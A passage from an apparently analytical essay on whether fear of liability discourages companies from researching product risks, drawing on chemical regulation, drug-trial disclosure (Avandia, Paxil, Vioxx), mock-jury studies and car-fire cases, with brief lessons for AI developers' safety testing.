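| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 10% | 82% |

A partial assessment was possible about three times as often for drugs and pesticides, which manufacturers generally had to test before sale, as for the unregulated chemicals. But the testing rules left large gaps. The judgments about quality rest on only 100 dossiers, so the smaller differences may mean little.

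Among the unregulated chemicals, companies had not tested those they produced in large amounts more often than the rest, and they had not done more testing when a chemical's physical and chemical properties concerned the committee. This is hard to reconcile with the view that liability compels diligence, since a chemical sold in large amounts can injure more people. It also suggests that cost does not fully explain the lack of testing, because a company with large sales can more easily afford a test. When companies did test, they usually chose the cheapest and quickest tests, which reveal the least about long-term harm.

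Wagner later counted the toxicity studies in public databases, and the patents, that mentioned each of 43 chemicals covered by a federal right-to-know law on chemical releases. There were typically between 10 and 1,000 patents for every study. The correlation between the number of patents and the number of long-term animal studies was 0.09, which is close to zero. She concluded that manufacturers were investing heavily in new uses for these chemicals and far less in learning whether they were safe.

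The ratio exaggerates the contrast. A patent counted if it mentioned the chemical anywhere, and, as Wagner acknowledges, a chemical needs only a limited number of safety studies. She also started with chemicals whose toxicity the government lacked the data to estimate, so they were likely to look poorly studied. The weak correlation is more informative, but the correlation was 0.6 for studies of human populations, perhaps because widely used chemicals attract outside researchers.

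A larger problem with all these counts is that a study a company had kept in its files would look the same as one that nobody had done.

### A duty to report without a duty to test

In the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, Congress declared that chemical manufacturers and processors should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals' effects. In practice, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried much of the burden. Before it could require tests of a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or reach people or the environment in substantial amounts. These findings required some evidence, and in 1987 a federal appeals court sent one testing rule back because EPA had limited evidence that people might be exposed to the chemical.

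GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found in 1980 that the law had not yet led to the testing of a single chemical. By 1989, according to Wagner, EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) concluded that the law's standards were so high that they usually discouraged EPA from acting. About 62,000 of the 72,000 chemicals in EPA's inventory were already on the market when it began reviewing new ones in 1979.

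Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical and include any test results they had, but they generally did not have to run tests. Wagner cites a 1983 study by another congressional office, which found that only about 17% of these notices contained any safety information on long-term effects. If a notice contained no test results, EPA usually considered whether the chemical's structure resembled that of a known poison.

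The duty to report evidence of risk was much stricter. Under section 8(e) of TSCA, a company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately inform EPA, unless it knows the agency already has the information. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* says this requirement addressed concern about manufacturers that had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

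Section 8(e) requires companies to report only what they actually know. A company that has studied a chemical and found cancer in laboratory animals must report it, but it would have had nothing to report if it had not done the study. The law could therefore discourage research, as the disclosure rules do in Polinsky and Shavell's model. It could also fail if companies did the research but did not report the results.

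### The studies in companies' files

By 1991 EPA had brought several cases against companies that had not reported risks. Some had found serious effects but discounted them after weighing other evidence. EPA wanted companies to report such findings without evaluating them further. Companies complained that very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. They had an interest in saying so, but EPA took the complaint seriously enough to offer them a deal.

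Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a participating company agreed to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would seek no further civil penalties under section 8(e) for those studies. The agency also warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

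The cap made a thorough search much cheaper for a company with a large backlog, because the company paid nothing more after about 167 studies at $6,000 each. The agreement also discouraged companies from withholding studies, because EPA could still impose its ordinary penalties for a reportable study that a company had found and left out.

The program ended in May 1996. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2017), 123 companies joined and made about 10,500 submissions, an average of about 85 each. Those were more than half of the 20,070 initial submissions EPA received under section 8(e) between 1977 and November 2015.

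These companies had done the research without disclosing it, which is different from choosing not to do it. Wagner had considered whether manufacturers were testing their products and keeping the results private, but she thought this was unlikely to be widespread because courts had punished companies so heavily for what was in their files. The 10,500 submissions are strong evidence that she underestimated how common it was.

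The submitted studies don't show how much research companies had avoided. Some were probably borderline, since a company that had reached the cap could add doubtful ones at no extra cost. But companies had no reason to submit reassuring studies, so their files probably held much more research than EPA received. Because many studies may have concerned the same chemicals, thousands of other chemicals could still have been untested.

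The program also suggests that fear of private lawsuits was not the main reason for companies' secrecy. EPA's promise covered only its own penalties, so people who claimed that a chemical had injured them could still sue. The public could also read the submissions, except for trade secrets that companies asked EPA to keep confidential, which sometimes included a chemical's identity. A modest, predictable penalty and a credible threat of a larger one were still enough to get 123 companies to disclose.

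Some companies investigated a danger but left little record of what they found. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) describes how A.H. Robins had a staff scientist examine 303 used strings from its Dalkon Shield contraceptive because employees feared that the strings could carry bacteria into the womb. He found defects in all but 35. Company officials later swore that no written records of the examinations or their results existed.

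Despite the legal risk, companies investigate their products' effects when the answers are commercially useful. According to Wagner, tobacco companies studied nicotine far more than outsiders did and apparently learned that traces of ammonia could make cigarettes more addictive.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 2004 EPA brought a case against the company for failing to report what it knew about the chemical's risks. EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history, and spend $6.25 million on two environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts were under section 8(e) and involved information on human health, contamination and animal studies, some of it from as early as 1981. DuPont admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said it had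 interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*.

Private lawsuits cost DuPont far more. To settle a class action by people whose drinking water contained PFOA, the company agreed to pay for an independent panel of epidemiologists. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

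This supports part of Wagner's theory. DuPont's findings did not prove that PFOA had caused any particular person's cancer, and without the panel many of the plaintiffs would have struggled to prove it. But the lawsuits led to the missing research, so a company can't count on such evidence never being produced. DuPont's silence may have delayed these claims by many years, which could have been worth a lot to the company even though it eventually paid.

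### Changing who bears the cost of ignorance

Companies tested more when outsiders put pressure on them, even though the liability rules stayed the same. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reported that the public record lacked even basic screening tests for most of the chemicals US industry used in the largest amounts. EPA and the manufacturers' trade association confirmed this. The industry then agreed to test 2,800 chemicals by 2004, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $700 million, according to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*.

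That is about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical. Large manufacturers could evidently afford this, and the prospect of lawsuits didn't stop them from agreeing. Also, because the program was joint, no company had to face bad publicity alone. However, these were basic screening tests, which are less likely than a long cancer study to give plaintiffs the evidence they need.

California had already tried to discourage businesses from staying ignorant of chemical risks. Under Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, a business with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For a listed carcinogen, the business can omit the warning if it proves that the exposure poses no significant risk, which generally means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.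 Private citizens can sue to enforce the law without proving that anyone fell ill.

A business that doesn't know how much of a listed chemical people absorb from its product therefore has a reason to find out, or to change the product. But it can also just add a warning. Warnings are usually cheaper than studies, and they are now so common that many Californians ignore them. The law also doesn't cover unlisted chemicals, so a company may still gain if nobody discovers that its chemical belongs on the list. Since January 2025 the state has required new short-form warnings to name at least one listed chemical, with a transition period until 2028. This makes the warnings more informative but doesn't require more research.

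The European Union went further with REACH, a regulation in force since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it, a rule known as "no data, no market". Larger amounts require more data. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

Registration did not guarantee good data. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it checked in detail. It had chosen many of these because it suspected gaps, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. Companies often relied on data from similar chemicals, partly because REACH allows new animal tests only as a last resort. In 2020 the EU required the agency to check at least 20% of registrations, up from 5%. The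 European Commission planned to propose a wider revision of REACH by the end of 2025 but postponed it.

Since the United States amended TSCA in 2016, EPA has been able to require tests by order, without the slower process of making a rule, when it needs information to review a new chemical or evaluate the risks of an existing one. EPA (2020) describes this as an expansion of its explicit authority. The agency has since ordered tests of several solvents and of chemicals related to PFOA. But the law still sets no minimum package of tests for every chemical, and EPA must justify the tests it orders. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down an order to test the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane because the agency had not adequately shown that it needed the test.

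REACH is the strongest of these rules because a company can't sell its product until it has submitted data. REACH still needed a regulator with enough staff to check the quality of the data.

### How much liability explains

Liability may have discouraged companies from testing chemicals, but other factors could also explain why they tested so little. Testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in the early 1980s, and competitors got the results for free. Customers rarely rewarded companies for testing. Wagner cites a study of nine companies that found that product design was so divided among departments that managers could wrongly assume someone else had tested for safety.

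The 1984 survey can't separate these explanations, because it compares products under different regulations, not under different liability rules. Makers of drugs and pesticides also faced lawsuits, and plaintiffs could use their test results against them. They still tested more, which shows that regulation can outweigh whatever deterrent effect liability has, but not how large that effect is.

For latent diseases, the difficulty of proving harm explains the lack of testing better than companies' fear of what a test would reveal, as in the economic illustration when victims rarely win. The audit program also suggests that many companies were willing to study their chemicals but preferred to keep the results to themselves. The chemical record is fairly good evidence that the threat of lawsuits failed to produce enough testing, but only weak evidence that it reduced testing.

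### What carries over to AI

Laws that require an AI developer to report only the incidents it learns about could fail in the same way as section 8(e), because a developer that knows of no incidents has nothing to report. A developer may have done more research than it has published, so counting its papers and system cards would underestimate what it knows.

Other features of the chemical industry apply less well to AI. Many chatbot injuries should be easier to prove than latent disease, so a developer has more reason to expect a successful lawsuit. There are also far fewer frontier models than industrial chemicals, and each brings in enough money to pay for many tests. Both differences should make a developer more willing to test than a typical chemical manufacturer was. But a developer may change its model every few months, so its test results go out of date much sooner than those for a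 chemical, which stays the same.

Regulators could also point chemical companies to established laboratory tests, but orders to test still sometimes failed. DuPont's 2005 settlement included a $5 million study of whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* reports that the independent laboratory made multiple attempts to characterize the chemicals. In 2013, DuPont had to spend the remaining $1.5 million on research instruments for two universities instead. A regulator that ordered an AI developer to measure whether its model would try to escape human control might face the same problem, since researchers would first have to develop a reliable test.

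## Evidence from drug safety testing

Like chemical makers, drug makers face lawsuits, but they must also test their products before selling them. This requirement helps explain why the National Research Council found more safety data on drugs than on unregulated chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if trials show that it works and is acceptably safe. Approval doesn't generally protect the company from later lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label.

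A drug company can't skip a trial it needs for approval, even if it fears lawsuits, so liability can only influence its optional research.

### Research that companies can choose to do

Drug trials before approval are often too small or short to reveal a modest increase in a common illness. The FDA approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Nissen (2013) writes in *Rosiglitazone* that the early trials recorded more heart problems among patients taking it. The estimated rate was 1.8 times as high, but the data were consistent with anything from a slightly lower rate to one more than three times as high.

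A company can learn more about its drug by running a longer trial, pooling the results of old trials, comparing the drug with a competitor's, or testing it for a new use. Regulators sometimes require such work, but otherwise the company decides whether to do it. European authorities required GSK to run RECORD, a long trial of Avandia's effects on the heart. Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order studies of an approved drug if it sees signs of a serious risk.

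The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), which drew on over 250,000 pages of documents from GSK and others, shows how the company made some of these decisions. By 2005, GSK knew that patients in RECORD were having heart problems and other relevant events at about 3.5% a year, instead of the 11% it had planned for, so the trial might be inconclusive. Meanwhile a competitor, Takeda, was testing whether its own diabetes drug prevented heart attacks and strokes. GSK's staff proposed another heart trial to protect Avandia's market share, and planned to decide on it after seeing Takeda's results. One document described the "European Commercial Need" for the study. The planning documents quoted in the report discuss sales but not lawsuits.

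### How unpublished paroxetine trials led to a public register

GSK had sponsored five trials of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in children and adolescents. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, GSK ran them to qualify for six more months of patent protection, which a federal law offered to companies that tested their drugs in children. A company could earn the extension whatever the results, and without publishing them.

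The reward led companies to run the studies but did little to make the results public. In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had withheld results showing that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo in young people and sometimes made suicidal thoughts more likely. The lawsuit cited a 1998 memo about how to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit the commercial damage.

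GSK denied the charges. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings. GSK settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of all its trials completed since 27 December 2000. It also had to post older trials likely to affect a doctor's judgment, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*. GSK had announced in June that it would publish details of its studies, but the settlement set deadlines, as Fox News reported.

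Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, described GSK's register as the industry's first comprehensive one. GSK first posted results from 65 trials of Avandia, which 30 employees spent a month assembling.

Spitzer's suit concerned concealment, so it did not depend on whether GSK should have known more about paroxetine.

### What outsiders found in the register

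Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, asked GSK for individual patient records from its Avandia trials. The company would share them only if its own statistician did the analysis, and Nissen refused. He and the statistician Kathy Wolski used public summaries instead.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, screened 116 trials and analyzed 42. They found 35 of the 42 through GSK's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. The 42 trials included 15,560 patients who took rosiglitazone and 12,283 who took a placebo or other drugs.

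There were 86 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 72 in the control group, but the rate was slightly lower with rosiglitazone, at 0.55% compared with 0.59%. Adding up the trials this way can mislead, because they enrolled different kinds of patients and some put many more people in one group than the other. Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons. They estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. They estimated a 64% increase in the odds of death from cardiovascular causes, but the interval included no increase.

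They acknowledged that most of the trials were not designed to study heart disease and that reclassifying a few events could change the result. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) likewise warned in *Rosiglitazone* that results based on so few events can vary substantially with the method.

GSK had already pooled its own trials and estimated in 2005 that Avandia increased the risk of ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, by 29%. A larger analysis in 2006 put the increase at 31%. Nissen writes that GSK did the 2005 analysis because the World Health Organization insisted. GSK says it voluntarily gave the FDA data on the drug's heart effects that year, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

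GSK had also posted its pooled results on its website, so it had not simply hidden the study. But its public response to Nissen's paper differed from what it said privately. A peer reviewer who also consulted for GSK leaked the paper to the company, and GSK's statistician found no statistical reason to disregard it. GSK's head of research told colleagues by email that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had reached comparable conclusions about ischemia. When the paper appeared two weeks later, GSK said that it strongly disagreed with the conclusions.

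### What later research showed

In July 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased the risk of heart problems (*Thiazolidinediones*), but 22 to 1 to keep it on sale (GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*). The FDA added a warning about heart attacks that year, and in 2010 it restricted who could take the drug.

The evidence that rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks then weakened. The RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and found almost no difference in its main outcome, cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays combined. The estimated risk of heart attack was 14% higher with rosiglitazone, but the trial recorded too few heart attacks to settle the question, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*.

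The FDA had GSK hire Duke University to check the trial patient by patient, and Duke agreed with the company. One FDA reviewer objected that Duke had relied on GSK's records and received $3 million from the company (Associated Press, *US panel wants changes to Avandia safety measures*, 2013). In 2013, the agency lifted its prescribing restrictions. The FDA (2015) explained that the data had not shown a higher risk of heart attack than with two standard diabetes drugs.

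GSK eventually let outside researchers analyze patients' individual records. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used records of 21,156 patients in 33 trials. The odds of a heart attack were 17% higher with rosiglitazone, but the confidence interval ran from 8% lower to 51% higher. The odds of heart failure were 54% higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross later reported in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (2021) that they had undercounted deaths in four trials, but said this did not affect their overall conclusions.

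Avandia probably causes heart failure, which was already on its label before Nissen's paper. It is still uncertain whether the drug causes heart attacks, which was the main allegation in the lawsuits. GSK might have fared better in 2007 if it had given Nissen the patient records, because the fuller data later produced a smaller estimate of the heart attack risk.

### What GSK paid

GSK faced more than 13,000 claims over Avandia. According to unnamed sources in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Glaxo pays $460 million to resolve Avandia suits* (2010), it agreed to pay about $460 million to settle roughly 10,000 of them, an average of about $46,000 each. An analyst called this exceptionally good news because investors had been expecting $6 billion. Fierce Pharma's *GSK settles bulk of Avandia suits for $460M* reported that GSK had agreed two months earlier to pay $60 million to settle another 700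 claims.

Governments obtained more than the patients did. GSK pleaded guilty to omitting safety data from its annual reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, although it had given the agency the data in other forms, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). It also settled, without any finding of liability, civil claims that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety. The plea and the civil settlement were part of a $3 billion agreement covering several drugs, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported a further settlement with state governments.

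| Avandia payment | Amount ($ million) | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Two settlements with patients, 2010 | about 520 | The drug caused heart attacks and strokes, and GSK hid the risk |
| Criminal fine, 2012 | 243 | Annual reports to the FDA omitted safety data |
| Federal and state civil settlement, 2012 | 657 | GSK misled doctors about safety |
| Settlement with 37 states and the District of Columbia, 2012 | 90 | GSK kept known risks from the public |

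These payments add up to about $1.5 billion, not counting the claims that remained after 2010. Avandia's annual sales fell from about $3 billion before Nissen's paper to $1.1 billion in 2009, so GSK was losing more revenue each year than it paid in these settlements and fines combined.

### What a competitor would learn

A competitor might decide that posting the trials was GSK's mistake. None of the unpublished trials could have shown much alone, but together they helped produce a result that cost the company most of the drug's sales and brought thousands of lawsuits. A cautious lawyer might advise running fewer small trials after approval, since each one adds to the data outsiders can pool.

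The same lawyer would have less reason to advise against pooling the company's own trials. Once the results are public, anyone can combine them, so the company can't keep evidence of causation from plaintiffs by not doing the analysis itself. This weakens the protection that Wagner thought manufacturers got from ignorance. If GSK had never done its own analyses, the patients could still have relied on Nissen's, although they would have had less proof of what the company knew.

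GSK paid about two-thirds of the $1.5 billion to governments over what it told, or failed to tell, doctors and regulators. A competitor could avoid much of that cost without doing less research, by reporting its data properly and making no unsupported claims about safety.

But the competitor would still fear losing customers. Walker (2010) reports in *GlaxoSmithKline Hid Negative Avandia Data* that a GSK executive wrote of unfavorable data on Avandia in 2001, "we would hope that these do not see the light of day." The company had estimated that it would lose $600 million from 2002 to 2004 if poor study results became public.

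### Merck and Vioxx

Merck also studied its drug and then played down a bad result. Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, heart attacks were several times more common with Vioxx than with naproxen. Merck argued that this was because naproxen had protected the heart rather than because Vioxx had damaged it. In 2005, editors of the journal that published the trial said the article had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

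Merck could have tested its explanation with a trial designed to study heart attacks. *The New York Times* reported in 2004 that executives had considered and rejected such a trial in 2000, and that, according to an internal slide, there was no compelling marketing need for one. The answer came from a trial with a commercial purpose, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Patients taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In November 2007 the company agreed to set up a $4.85 billion fund for patients who had suffered heart attacks or strokes, according to *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*.

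The rejected trial is better evidence of strategic ignorance than anything in the Avandia case. But the reported reason for rejecting it was marketing, and the threat of lawsuits did not stop Merck from running the trial that ended sales of Vioxx.

### Requiring companies to report results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 applied some of GSK's commitments to the whole industry. Those responsible for drug and medical device trials must register most of them, other than the earliest ones, on a public website soon after enrolling the first patient. They must generally post summary results within a year of collecting the main data, but can delay this in some cases, such as when a product is awaiting its first approval. Fines for violations can exceed $10,000 a day.

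Registration lets outsiders distinguish trials that nobody ran from trials whose results are missing, which was a problem that made the chemical record hard to interpret. It doesn't cover every kind of research. For example, a company that pools its old trials doesn't have to register the analysis.

Compliance was poor at first. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined over 13,000 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Only 13% had reported results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) looked at 4,209 trials due to report under stricter regulations that took effect in 2017 and found that 41% had reported on time. By the time of the study, 64% had reported, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

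Companies had better reporting records than universities in both studies. In the earlier one, companies reported results on time for 17% of their trials, compared with about 6% for trials funded by neither companies nor the National Institutes of Health. Universities rarely sell the drugs they test and have much less to fear from lawsuits by injured patients, so fear of product liability can't be the main reason for missing results. Companies may do better because they employ staff to deal with regulators, and universities might publish more if someone enforced the reporting rule.

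We can't tell from the compliance figures whether compulsory disclosure reduces the number of optional trials, as economic models predict it might. Requiring the trials too may be a better way to prevent that. After the dispute over Avandia, the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs for large trials of the drugs' effects on the heart. The trials were meant only to rule out harm, but according to AJMC, one of them showed in 2015 that a new class of drugs helped against heart failure. Manufacturers then paid for further trials to confirm the benefit. They had apparently undervalued this research, which suggests that liability is not the only reason companies do too little of it.

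### Studies of liability and innovation

Economists have measured how liability affects new products, though not how it affects decisions to study risks. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) used insurance data from the early 1980s to compare US manufacturers facing different liability costs. Companies with moderate liability costs spent more on research and development than those with low ones, but very high costs reduced spending. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

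Some of that spending may have gone to safety tests, but the data don't separate safety tests from other research. A company could also have spent the money replacing a suspect design without finding out how dangerous it was.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in liability risk for companies that supplied implant materials. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Implant patents then fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting on the materials hardly changed.

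This is good evidence that liability can stop useful work, partly because the lawsuits had little to do with most of the affected implant makers. But the suppliers had very little to gain from a market that exposed them to huge claims. A company that earns billions from its main product is less likely to abandon it. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, which seldom produces anything to patent.

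*Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2020) compares prescription drug use in states with different risks of punitive damages. Where the risk was greater, people used more prescription drugs if the state did not cap damages for pain and suffering, and fewer if it did. The proposed explanation is that drug companies operate nationally while doctors work under one state's law. Tougher rules in one state may barely affect how a company makes its drug, but could shift blame from doctors to the company and so make doctors more willing to prescribe.

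The same reasoning suggests why differences between states reveal little about research. A drug company doesn't run separate safety programs for Texas and Ohio, so comparing states could miss even a large national effect of liability on testing.

### Studying and publishing

The drug cases are better evidence that companies suppress or play down results than that liability stops research. GSK and Merck kept running trials under the threat of lawsuits because they needed approval, wanted a longer patent or hoped to sell more. They had much less reason to publicize bad results.

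These cases can't rule out that fear of lawsuits also prevented research. They became public because the companies had produced damaging documents, and a company that decided against a study would be less likely to attract investigators. If its lawyers had advised against the study, their advice would usually be privileged, and therefore missing from the files that plaintiffs and senators obtained.

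An AI developer can avoid studying a risk more easily than a drug company can, because in most places it needs no approval before release and laws such as SB 53 largely let it choose its own tests. System cards resemble the summaries in GSK's register, but developers often test for different things in different ways. Outsiders were able to pool 42 of the Avandia trials because those trials had counted the same two outcomes in treated and untreated patients. To study chatbots and self-harm in the same way, they would need developers to run comparable tests and publish the results even when they aren't alarming.

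## How juries and lawyers treat internal risk records

Fear of lawsuits discourages risk research only if a record of the research increases what a company expects to pay and the company's advisers act on that. Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of the increase. Interviews with lawyers and documents from a few large companies show that companies respond mostly by changing what they write down rather than what they study.

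### Experiments with mock jurors

The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), tested whether jurors punish a company for having weighed a safety improvement against its cost. He gave each of 489 people eligible for jury service one version of a short account of a car accident and asked whether they would award punitive damages, and how much. In the main versions, the company had decided against changing the car's electrical system, which would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design.

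Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages* (2002), added two more versions, which he showed to another 206 people. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the results of both studies:

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | 1 |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | about the same | 3.5 |
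| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | no lower | 10 |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company said it never used | 89% | 3 |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | 1 |

The company that placed the highest value on a life, the road safety regulator's figure of $3 million, received the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that this figure served as an anchor, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety.

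These differences could change a company's decisions. Suppose the families of all ten victims sued, and each received $800,000 plus the median punitive award. The company would pay $18 million if it had done no analysis, $43 million if it had valued lives at the court award, and $108 million if it had used the regulator's figure. Only the first sum is less than the $40 million cost of the safer design. A company that expected its analysis to favor the cheaper design would therefore save money by choosing that design without doing the analysis.

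Still, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company with no analysis, which had thought there might be some risk but had not looked into it.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about risk research than they might seem. In every version the company left the danger in place, and the versions differed in how it had justified this. None described a company that studied a danger and then fixed most of it, or one that measured a danger without putting a price on lives, as an AI developer might when it tests how often a chatbot encourages self-harm.

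Viscusi attributed his results to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it really was. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that all the participants knew about the accident, and that Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. They may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money. If so, a record costs a company most when it documents that trade, and a plain report of test results might cost it much less.

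MacCoun also warned that simulations like this can show that a bias exists but are unsuitable for estimating its size in real trials. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, raised more objections to a group of jury experiments by Viscusi and other scholars. Exxon had largely funded the experiments while it was appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In one experiment, participants read a thirteen-sentence summary of the trial, with two sentences for the defendant's side. Most of Vidmar's detailed criticism concerns other experiments in the group, but Viscusi's participants also read only a brief account, and they decided alone. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, found much of the data valuable but thought the researchers neglected retribution, which many people consider a proper purpose of punitive damages.

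Real juries award punitive damages much less often than mock jurors do. Vidmar and a colleague found about 23 such awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998. Slightly over 7% of them, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. These figures leave out settlements, which a damaging document can also make more expensive. Still, a lawyer who took the 85% as a forecast would greatly overestimate the danger.

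### Carmakers' analyses in court

Viscusi designed his experiments with real verdicts in mind. In 1972 another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind, and the Pinto caught fire. The fire killed the driver and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a thirteen-year-old passenger. A jury later awarded $125 million in punitive damages. By then Ford had become notorious for a calculation that put the cost of preventing fires at $137.5 million, or $11 per vehicle, and the benefits at $49.6 million, valuing each life saved at $200,000.

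*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected much of the popular story. Ford's calculation was about fires in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The company had prepared it in response to a proposed federal regulation, and the $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a traffic death cost society. The regulator had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires by 1977, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands some critics had claimed. Schwartz thought the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, though somewhat worse in this kind of accident.

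Viscusi writes that plaintiffs used the calculation in court to portray Ford as callous. The appeals court that upheld a reduced punitive award instead emphasized Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and a 1971 report that had recommended delaying improvements to save $20.9 million. The crash tests were ordinary risk research, and they hurt Ford because it had sold the car without acting on them.

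General Motors (GM) had a similar document. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth $2.20 per new car, again valuing each life at $200,000. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59 per car. By Viscusi's calculation, the change would have been worth about $77 per car if GM had valued lives as economists did at the time of the trial. A better analysis would have favored moving the tank, and there might have been no lawsuit.

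Awards of this size seldom survived:

| Case | Jury's punitive award | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grimshaw v. Ford | $125 million | The trial judge cut it to $3.5 million |
| Stubblefield v. Ford | $8 million | An appeals court upheld it |
| Moseley v. General Motors | $101 million | An appeals court ordered a new trial |
| Jimenez v. Chrysler | $250 million | An appeals court threw it out |
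| Anderson v. General Motors (the Malibu case) | $4.8 billion | The trial judge cut it to about $1.1 billion, and the parties later settled |

Viscusi chose several of these cases because the awards were enormous. He doesn't compare them with similar accidents in which the carmaker had no written analysis, so the cases can't show how much the documents added to the awards. But executives and their lawyers probably remember the verdicts better than the appeals.

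### Words to avoid at General Motors

In 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. GM's agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made public some of the training GM had given its staff on how to write about problems.

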